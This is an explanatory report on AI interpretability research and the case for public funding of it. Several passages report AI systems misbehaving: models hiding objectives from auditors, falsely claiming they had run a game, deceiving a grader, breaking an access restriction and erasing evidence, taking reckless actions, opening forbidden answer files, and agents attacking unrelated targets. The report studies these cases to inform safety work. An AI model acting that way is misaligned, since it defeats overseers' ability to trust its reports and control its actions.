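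Written reasoning is unreliable partly because of how models are trained. Rewarding only the final answer does little to make a model describe accurately how it reached that answer. If developers also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave out the bad part and behave as before. Barez and colleagues describe a similar effect in the models that inserted flaws in 2024, where training against the bad behaviour often taught the models to hide it better. Training on the reasoning can therefore destroy a useful source of warnings.

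More capable models may also be better at controlling what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published in September 2026, ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without being caught. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The model also scored slightly higher for "unfaithful thinking" than Claude Opus 5, though lower than two other recent models. But this score measures whether the reasoning would surprise someone who had read only the answer, so it reveals little about whether the reasoning gives the answer's true cause.

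Training can also make models better at reporting on themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own response. The models improved even on kinds of questions that the training had not covered. It would be more useful if models could explain their behaviour in their own words, but training them to do this had mixed results.

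### Whether the tools help auditors

To help prevent a catastrophe, these tools must let investigators find more than they would without them. In the best-known test, a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated grader in its training would reward, whether or not users wanted it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

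The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Access clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show how much interpretability contributed, because searching the training data was also a powerful method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents that could read English descriptions of its activations. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

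Four human teams and one model are a very small sample, and people who already know the answer can't play the same game again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or making up citations. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any of the ten was right.

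| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

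The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals and used a second AI model to produce a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers. Tools that read or changed activations helped a little with the easiest models to investigate, but on average they made the agent less successful with the models trained most strongly not to confess. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped in some cases. The agent found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without SAEs and in 8 with them, but two of the conversation-based tools raised this to 15.

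The investigating agent was part of the problem. In one case the SAE showed features related to competitive programming, which pointed to the model's habit of faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. The adjustment for honesty was harmful because it often made models confess to faults they did not have.

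Results like these also depend on how researchers build the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that, for gender bias, interpretability tools revealed less about models that had kept more of their original conversational ability. A frontier model with a fault that nobody planted would presumably have kept all of that ability. Conversation alone can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

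Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users, rather than planting faults, and ran experiments to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled it. They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use an interpretability tool.

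None of the three tools tested, which included SAEs and the English descriptions, improved the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the changes that did alter the behaviour, the English descriptions stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers did not let the tools change anything inside the model, so the study isn't evidence against methods that work by intervention. It is still the most worrying of these results for explaining natural failures, because all three tools had done well in earlier games with planted failures.

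Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme plans another test, a competition between red teams and blue teams in which the blue teams will have to detect deceptive behaviour that they do not know about in advance.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should expect less from this line of work. Besides their argument about size, they point to the field's record. Over more than a decade, researchers have taken up one method after another with enthusiasm, then found that it explained less than they had hoped. Hendrycks and Hiscott count SAEs among these disappointments. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the brain, which people often understand better by studying overall patterns than by tracing each part. They therefore prefer to work from the top down, studying broad patterns of activity.

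In a 2025 survey of the field's open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. All three are unsolved. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lose information when they split up activations, descriptions can fail on new texts, and the usual checks give good scores even for networks that have learned nothing. Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs can be improved enough to reveal a model's true concepts, and are not sure that such concepts exist.

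The evidence for the top-down alternative is mixed. Linear probes, which find a broad pattern without explaining how the model produces it, have done very well. But the honesty adjustment in AuditBench also relied on a broad pattern, and it made the investigator perform much worse. Researchers who work from the top down still need to check what a pattern means.

Interpretability researchers have replied in two different ways. Some still aim for a full understanding. Bau, McGrath and colleagues wrote in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025) that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", because people can always open an AI model and inspect its calculations. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Researchers extracted new concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters.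 This shows that people can learn something from a system that surpasses them, but not that they can learn everything.

Others have lowered their aims. Smith and colleagues argue that an approximate picture may be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a deceptive model, and that researchers should judge each method by whether it beats simpler ones on a real task. Nanda, who worked on that study, has since moved his whole team to this approach. He concedes a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott by giving up, for now, on a complete explanation.

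Barez and colleagues find that researchers in the field often assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". The most direct evidence comes from companies that now use these methods on their own frontier models.

### Interpretability in the safety assessments of 2026

Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors now commonly use English descriptions of activations to check models before release. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a task in which the model was told not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although it never mentioned one in writing. In another case, an early version of the model broke through an access restriction and removed the evidence,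 which the descriptions characterised as an attempt to avoid detection.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the internal signs of concealment and strategic manipulation in discussing whether people can keep such models under control. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the next model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. This is useful because a developer would correct a model that misunderstands a rule differently from one that knowingly ignores it.

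The September assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows most clearly how a company uses the method. An AI investigator read transcripts together with descriptions of the activations and looked for places where the two disagreed. Another AI model sorted the findings into groups, and people reviewed them. In one transcript, the model told a user that its new strategy for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs". It could not run the game, and the descriptions indicated that it knew it was making this up. In other transcripts, the model appeared to decide on a harmful action before reasoning at length about whether to take it. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to serious misalignment.

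This is real progress since 2025, when the main evidence came from planted faults and small models. But the investigator worked on transcripts that ordinary monitoring had already flagged, and most of them came from an early version of the model. So the method mainly explained known problems, and it could easily have missed one that never showed in the model's behaviour. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during tests of the model's hacking skills. Its assessment does not list interpretability as a reason for the change.

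Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's conclusions about Claude. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and versions of the tool for several open models, so other researchers can test the method, but for Claude they have to rely on what Anthropic chooses to publish. In 2025, Bau and colleagues described the same problem with OpenAI's models. Academics who wanted to study how models reason worked mostly on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because they could look inside it.

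## Why should governments pay when AI companies already do this research?

Most of the evidence about the newest frontier models comes from Anthropic, which studies its own models at its own expense. Investors have put more than $200 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research. A government that funds the same research may therefore be paying for work that companies would have done anyway. The case for public money depends on how much useful research there is that companies have no reason to do, or would do but not share.

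### The public-good argument

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using. The usual example is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship, whether or not the ship's owner has paid. Each shipowner can wait for another to build one, so private buyers pay for too few.

One developer can use a published method for detecting deception in AI models without leaving less for others. Keeping such a method secret may help its developer only for a while, because researchers change jobs and rivals can look for the method once they know it exists.

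Suppose a project to develop such a method costs $10 million (all the figures in this example are invented). The method is worth $4 million to each of five AI companies, because it helps them fix faults in their products. It is worth another $30 million to the public, because it slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The total value is

5 × $4 million + $30 million = $50 million

or five times the cost. But a company that paid for the project alone would lose $6 million, so none does.

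The five companies could split the cost. If each paid $2 million, each would come out $2 million ahead. But a company that refused to pay would do even better, because the other four could pay $2.5 million each and still profit, and it would get the method for free. Those who pay come out ahead as long as there are at least three of them, so each company has a reason to hold back and hope that three others will pay.

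Companies sometimes pool their money for safety research. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts its size at just over $10 million. That is small for a group that includes some of the world's richest companies. Some of the announced grants fund tests of how well AI agents can hack and whether they can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

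The $30 million is harder to collect than the companies' shares. If the method averts a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including people who have never used AI, but nobody charges them for it. A company's fear of causing the catastrophe doesn't fully make up for this, because it cannot lose more than it owns, and the harm could be many times greater. Its owners and staff also have a personal reason to care, since they would be among the victims, but they are a tiny share of the people at risk.

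The same problem arises between countries. A safer American model also protects people in India, so a government that counts only the benefit to its own citizens will spend too little.

Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, made an early version of this argument to the House science committee in October 2023. In his testimony, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, he accepted that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI worldwide, but asked the committee to consider what they were spending it on. He argued that "market failures" explained why models' capabilities had grown much faster than people's understanding of them. Companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them. Watney wanted a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings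 of advanced models, though he called the comparison imperfect.

The Federation of American Scientists uses similar reasoning in its memo, noting that the national research plan is meant for high-risk work that industry is unlikely to take on because the commercial returns may not be immediate. AI Forge, a US programme that began funding university research in 2026, is also based on the claim that industry neglects these problems.

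The slow progress that Watney described is weak evidence of a market failure, because understanding a model may be harder than building one. If so, interpretability would lag behind even if companies spent the right amount on it. Comparing what companies spend with what the research is worth to society would give better evidence, but neither figure is public.

### What companies have to gain

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" over its competitors, especially in industries where customers will pay more for a decision that comes with an explanation. Mortgage lenders, for example, must by law be able to explain their decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that market. He told competitors who didn't want this to happen to invest more in interpretability themselves. He also set a goal for Anthropic to use interpretability to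 reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Some commercial uses already exist. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. The article also describes a training method that Goodfire published in November 2026. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise signs of cheating inside the model, and says this sharply reduces the impulse to cheat. It has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier models.

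Investors expect to make money from such work. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*) and another $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Amodei explained the investment by calling mechanistic interpretability one of the "best bets" for making neural networks understandable (Verdict, *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*).

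A third funding round, in February 2026, brought in $150 million and valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among the company's partners. It reports that Goodfire halved one language model's false statements and found a new class of signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model.

Companies also have the frontier models, the computing power to run them and many of the most experienced researchers. A public programme would need years to build up similar computing power and staff, and might never get the models.

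But companies don't have a commercial reason to fund all of the research needed. Customers will notice if a model makes fewer false statements, but they won't notice if it would try to seize power in a situation that hasn't arisen. The same tools may help with both problems, so commercial research will probably produce some safety benefits. Companies have less reason to pay for research that could delay their own products, such as measuring how often a deception detector misses deception. A business that sells interpretability tools has little reason to fund studies that might show a simpler method works better. Schmidt Sciences explicitly asks for negative results of this kind.

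In their 2025 submission for the US government's AI Action Plan, Bau and colleagues argue for public money on the basis of national competition, not catastrophic risk. They compare today's closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people and was worth $350 billion. AOL lost its position to companies such as Google, which made the open web understandable. They think the companies that make AI understandable will eventually dominate the industry in the same way.

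If that is true, it also weakens the case for a subsidy, because companies would have an enormous incentive to do the research themselves. Bau and colleagues could reply that the leading companies are making the same mistake as AOL, and that the work will take longer than investors are willing to wait. Goodfire's fundraising suggests that at least some investors will wait.

### When a grant adds nothing

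Additionality is the research that happens only because of the public money. In the example, it was the whole project, because no company would pay. If one of the five companies sold to banks and expected to gain $12 million from the method instead of $4 million, it would fund the project itself and make a profit of $2 million. If the government paid first, the same research would happen, so the additionality would be zero. The company would keep the $10 million it would have spent, and might use it to train a more powerful model.

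Officials can't observe what a company would have done without a grant, so they have to estimate it. If a project is worth $50 million and the probability that someone else would have paid is p, the expected value of a grant is

(1 − p) × $50 million

If there is a 50% chance that a company would do the project anyway, a $10 million grant buys an expected $25 million of value. The grant breaks even when that chance is 80%, and at 90% it buys only $5 million. A government can therefore justify the grant even if a company would probably do the work anyway, as long as the public benefit is large. But the public benefit is the hardest number to estimate. If the method did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the project would be worth $20 million instead of $50 million, and the grant would break even at 50%.

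The result changes if the company that expects to gain $12 million funds the project but keeps the method secret. The other four companies would each miss out on their $4 million gain, and the public benefit might fall from $30 million to $6 million, since only one company's models would become safer. The secret method would then be worth $18 million in all, compared with $58 million if it were published. A grant to a university that published the same method would therefore add $40 million of value, even though the company would have discovered it anyway.

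A grant that brings a discovery forward by three years could also be decisive if dangerous systems arrive during those years, even though the discovery would eventually have been made without the grant.

Money also adds little if there are too few people to do the work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If a university uses a public grant to hire a researcher away from Anthropic, the university gains a project but Anthropic may lose one.

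A government can reduce the risk that its money achieves nothing by asking companies to contribute. In the original example, a subsidy of just over $6 million would be enough to make the project profitable for a single company. Watney suggested that the National Science Foundation (NSF) bring together companies and philanthropies to fund public goods. To show the problem with leaving this to companies, he cited OpenAI's $1 million programme of cybersecurity grants, which he called far too small to shape research.

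Joint funding of this kind now exists in a neighbouring field, research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a pool of about $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### Independence, open publication and training

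Even if companies did enough research, people might not believe the results. A developer that examines its own model before release has a financial stake in the result. Watney pointed out that companies can choose the tests and testing methods that make their models look best. He wanted public money for shared tests and for ways to give outsiders access to models.

The Federation of American Scientists memo adds that it is unclear which companies do enough interpretability work. It suggests that NIST could develop standard measures, though it says this may be premature.

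Independent researchers need access as well as money, because the leading developers keep their models' internals closed. Bau and colleagues propose a technical solution, the National Deep Inference Fabric. Researchers send code to the computers where the model runs, and the code examines or changes the model's internal calculations. The owner keeps the parameters (the numbers that make up the model), monitors what researchers do and limits how much data they can download.

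Bau and colleagues ask the government for sustained funding for this system, a NIST working group to set standards for access, and computing power reserved for interpretability research. Bau directs the system, so he has an interest in its funding. The system works only for models whose owners agree to connect them, and a research grant can't force OpenAI or Anthropic to do so.

Researchers without such access can work on open models. Thinking Machines Lab offers them up to $50,000 each in credits for its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). This is useful, but researchers who depend on a company's credits may hesitate to criticise that company.

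Philanthropy can fund research that is independent of AI developers, but it doesn't always. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the team that makes its AI safety grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI and want their national companies to succeed. A mix of funders is probably safer than relying on one.

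AI companies already publish a good deal of research, which weakens the case for using public money to get open publication. In October 2026, for example, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay on neurons, the individual units of a neural network. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have a single main meaning. Nanda doubts that studying individual neurons can give a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with another. Because the essay is public, other researchers can test both Cammarata's estimate and Nanda's objection.

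But Goodfire could have kept the finding secret, and might do so with the next one. A public funder can require grantees to publish. This requirement matters most for results that would embarrass a developer or help its competitors. Some findings may be dangerous to publish, so it would need exceptions.

Training researchers is another kind of public good. A company may pay to train someone in interpretability, but a rival benefits if that person goes to work there. Companies still pay for some training. For example, Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for one academic year, with an option to renew (Mace AI, 2026). Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, says that universities let researchers develop methods that others can inspect and verify independently.

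Amodei thinks the field suits academics because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't need huge amounts of computing power, and he wants many more of them to join. But Watney told Congress that academics would have limited influence on AI research until they had access to public computing power.

Training researchers is also slow. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until the early 2030s, which could be too late. Many graduates will join AI companies, so the public will have paid to train some of the companies' staff. But funding doctorates will at least increase the number of people who can do the research, which a grant to established researchers may not.

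### Who pays now

There appears to be no public figure for what Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI spends on interpretability. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because company teams probably account for much of the total spending in the field. Their spending would also be hard to define, because an engineer who builds a probe to stop a chatbot from cheating is doing both interpretability and product development.

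Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds, but that figure doesn't show how much it has spent, and the money pays for sales and commercial research as well as basic science. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset covering the field up to June 2026, counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Of Goodfire's three rounds, it includes only the $50 million one, and adding the other two brings the total above $400 million. More than half of the $268 million went to two AI security companies, Protect AI and HiddenLayer.

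Philanthropic spending is easier to follow and has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives estimates for other donors. Its figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the funder's own because it counts grants from a broader set of funds.

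| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Together, these funders would give about $1.75 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses. The estimate for Longview, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The total may also count some money twice.

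These totals don't show how much goes to interpretability. The largest grants Coefficient Giving describes are for other work, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only $1.04 million in individual grants labelled interpretability, although researchers posted 657 papers on the subject in 2025.

That grant figure is too low. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry in an online database, records $1 million over two years from Coefficient Giving to a Harvard team working on interpretability, control and safety. Longterm Wiki also lists $743,500 for interpretability research at Stanford in 2025. Together, these two grants exceed the supposed total for the field. Other interpretability grants are probably listed under broader labels such as "technical safety".

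Schmidt Sciences runs one of the few large philanthropic programmes specifically for interpretability. Its 2026 pilot offers universities, national laboratories and nonprofits between $300,000 and $1 million per project for one to three years, plus computing power. Methods developed with the funding must outperform ones that work without access to a model's internals. Schmidt Sciences gives no total budget in its call for proposals, but says good results may lead to a much larger investment. It also funds some related work through a broader programme on trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million.

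Public spending is just as hard to separate by subject. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists about $340 million from government bodies in the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and the EU, most of it since 2023. Most of this money was for AI safety institutes, tests of dangerous abilities and other safety research, with no separate amount for interpretability. The paper concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But if the donor Coefficient Giving meets its target, it will commit about three times as much in 2026 as all those government bodies combined did over several years.

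In the US, a single public award can cover a wide range of topics. The NSF and NIST gave $20 million to TRAILS, a group of four universities that studies trustworthy AI. In August 2026, TRAILS divided about $515,000 among five new projects, as Ventsias (2026) reports in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*. Their aims include making autonomous drones safer and helping local governments with AI policy. One large grant from the Schmidt pilot would be almost twice the five grants combined.

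The growth in philanthropy raises the question of additionality again, because a public grant may now replace a donor's money instead of a company's. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that donors could eventually spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes, though only part of this would reach AI safety. A donor whose money is replaced can spend it on other safety work, so the public grant still has value, but it adds less interpretability research than its size suggests.

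Donors can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million in 2022. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, it had paid only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money. Governments could offer steadier support for doctoral students and shared computing systems, which need funding for years at a time. But public budgets can be unsteady too, and Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total US federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion in the title is for using AI in science, not for research to understand AI.

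## Should explainability come before other safety research and other policies?

If Congress puts explainability first, it will have less money for other work, such as testing AI models, protecting them from theft and enforcing laws. Jenny Marron of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that agencies had already lost money and staff and would have to make trade-offs. Much of the case for explainability depends on timing, because the research helps only if it produces usable methods before dangerous systems arrive.

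### The case for putting it first

In April 2025 Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He thought nobody could stop AI progress, but people could change the order in which they built things, and he wanted them to understand AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

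He added that even partial progress in the race helps, since each advance makes it easier to find problems. But the early advances may help little. In the hypothetical example of the 1,000 models, a test that caught only 20% of the dangerous ones hardly lowered the risk.

Amodei also thinks interpretability has a special role among safety methods, and suggests using it as a check on ordinary safety training. He compares it to the examples developers keep out of a model's training so they can test whether the model has learned the task or only memorised the answers. Safety training might only teach a model to look safe, and a separate check could reveal this. Like Nanda, he is therefore wary of using interpretability tools in training.

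Anthropic's blackmail test gives him some support, because only the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it had identified the scenario as artificial. Money spent on better safety training may be partly wasted if nobody can tell whether a model has really improved or only behaves well during tests.

Amodei was mainly addressing companies and researchers. The Federation of American Scientists used his timetable to call on the government to make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national research plan. According to its memo, if interpretability does not advance quickly enough, policymakers will have to choose between deploying very powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing deployment while rivals move ahead.

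The memo's timelines don't match well. The plan's priorities are meant to guide research for three to five years, so a 2025 plan would run out between 2028 and 2030, while Amodei's estimate of five to ten years ends between 2030 and 2035. The label could start useful work, but developing reliable methods would probably take at least one more plan.

The Center for AI Policy wants explainability to get priority when the government allocates public computing power, rather than when it awards grants. It argues that companies have the means to make AI explainable but prefer to work on "shiny products", while universities have better incentives but lack the hardware. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal pilot that began in early 2024, lends computing power to researchers. The government put in $30 million, and companies contributed up to $51 million: $20 million in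 computing credits from Microsoft, $30 million in support from Nvidia, and up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for using its models.

This would be a cheap way to help, but computing time is limited. The pilot's first priorities also included human health and the environment, and medical researchers can't use the hours that go to interpretability.

These arguments give good reasons to spend more on interpretability than governments did in 2025. But none of them includes a comparison with other safety research, which would be needed to show that interpretability should come first. Amodei himself says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to imply it is the only way to reduce the risk.

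### What else the money could buy

CNAS, for example, would spread the money across approaches without ranking interpretability above the others. One reason to spread it is that nobody knows which approach will work. Another is that two moderately good methods with different blind spots can be safer than one method with twice the funding.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a Federation of American Scientists memo (Kraprayoon, 2025), gives a competing list of three priorities: the science of evaluating what AI systems can do, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparation for a world with many AI agents. The first includes research on how AI systems learn and reason, which overlaps with interpretability, though the memo doesn't mention it by name.

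Kraprayoon chose these subjects by asking what companies would neglect. Defences against attacks by foreign states may take years to develop, and companies may have little reason to pay for them. Companies may also ignore failures that arise when many agents interact, because it is unclear who would be liable.

Interpretability does only moderately well by this standard. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has raised about twenty times the amount in the joint pool for research on interacting agents. Another $10 million would double that pool, but it would be a much smaller proportional increase in what companies and donors already spend on interpretability. This doesn't prove that the money would do more good in research on interacting agents, since a small field may have fewer good projects.

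Joe O'Brien of IAPS took a similar view of the federal AI Action Plan in 2025. O'Brien welcomed its programme for interpretability, control and robustness, but wanted it to take on other security and reliability topics, especially ones that industry neglects. O'Brien gave interaction between agents as an example.

The attack on Hugging Face a year later made that example look well chosen. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Examining a single copy of the model beforehand might not have revealed how it would behave in a group. But the incident is also an argument for explainability, because investigators would not know that one agent cited its peers' behaviour if they had been unable to read its reasoning.

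Robustness researchers try to make models behave properly even when someone attacks them or tries to trick them. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will one day let developers block such tricks systematically, but researchers can also make progress without looking inside models, by inventing new tricks and training models to resist them. Robustness research is therefore the more direct investment for a government that worries mainly about terrorists misusing AI.

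Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. A proof would give much stronger assurance than an inspection, which can always miss something. But nobody knows how to specify "does not deceive people" in mathematical terms. The method is better suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that keeps an agent off the internet. Proving that this program blocks every connection would help even if nobody understood the model.

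Security research protects the value of other safety research, since someone who steals an AI can ignore the original developer's safety checks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

The research areas also depend on one another. Behavioural tests are more convincing if an interpretability tool can show whether the model recognised them as tests. Interpretability researchers need good tests with known answers to check whether their tools work. A government that funded only one of these areas would get less from it.

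Congress could afford several of these options. Kraprayoon estimates that a fellowship for young researchers and a programme of small, fast grants would together cost about $40 million a year. Experienced researchers are scarcer than money on this scale, so the ranking matters most for deciding what they work on. There is a good case for spending a large share of their time on interpretability, but little evidence that it should come before other safety research.

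### Could the research finish in time?

A simple illustration shows how much depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose reliable methods will take between 5 and 10 years, with every date in that range equally likely. This is Amodei's range, although he didn't say how likely each date was. Suppose also that public funding would cut the time by a quarter, which is an invented figure. The range then becomes 3¾ to 7½ years. If dangerous AI arrives after t years, the chance that the methods are ready is

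without funding: (t − 5) / 5

with funding: (t − 3.75) / 3.75

with 0% as the minimum and 100% as the maximum.

| Dangerous AI arrives after | Methods ready without funding | Methods ready with funding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 0% | 7% |
| 5 years | 0% | 33% |
| 6 years | 20% | 60% |
| 7 years | 40% | 87% |
| 8 years | 60% | 100% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

Funding triples the chance that the methods will be ready by year 6. Funding makes no difference, however, if dangerous AI arrives in year 3, when the methods can't be ready, or in year 10, when they would be ready anyway. The race argument therefore supports public funding most strongly if dangerous AI and the methods are likely to arrive at about the same time. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive very soon should favour long research programmes less than someone who expects it in the early 2030s.

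Amodei gave his range in April 2025, so the third year ends in April 2028. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland and colleagues belong to, now expects a decisive change before then. Its new forecast relies heavily on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

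All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, reliable interpretability on Amodei's schedule will come too late, even with a public programme.

There are reasons to doubt the forecast. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026), so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer at under 4%, and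 a forecast that has changed this much could change again. AI that can do research is also not in itself a catastrophe, and any catastrophe may come some time later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. The end of 2028 is three years and eight months after Amodei's essay, while the funded research in the illustration takes at least three years and nine months.

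Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must not assume that the crucial events will come after 2027, and must not fail if they do. This is a sensible way to judge research grants. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in year 3 or year 6, funding still raises the overall chance of being ready from 10% to 30%, which is half the increase it would bring if arrival in year 6 were certain.

The table's assumption that the extra funding began in April 2025 makes new programmes look more effective than they would be. Funding that starts in spring 2027 can only cut the remaining time from 3–8 years to 2.25–6 years. The two-year delay lowers the chance of being ready by year 6 from 60% to 47%, and each further year of delay lowers it by about another seven percentage points.

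In another respect, the table may be too pessimistic. Amodei made his estimate before AI began to speed up AI research so much, and AI could speed up interpretability too. The Federation's memo suggests that companies could use their most advanced systems to do this. If AI sped up interpretability as much as the rest of AI research, interpretability would be no further behind than before.

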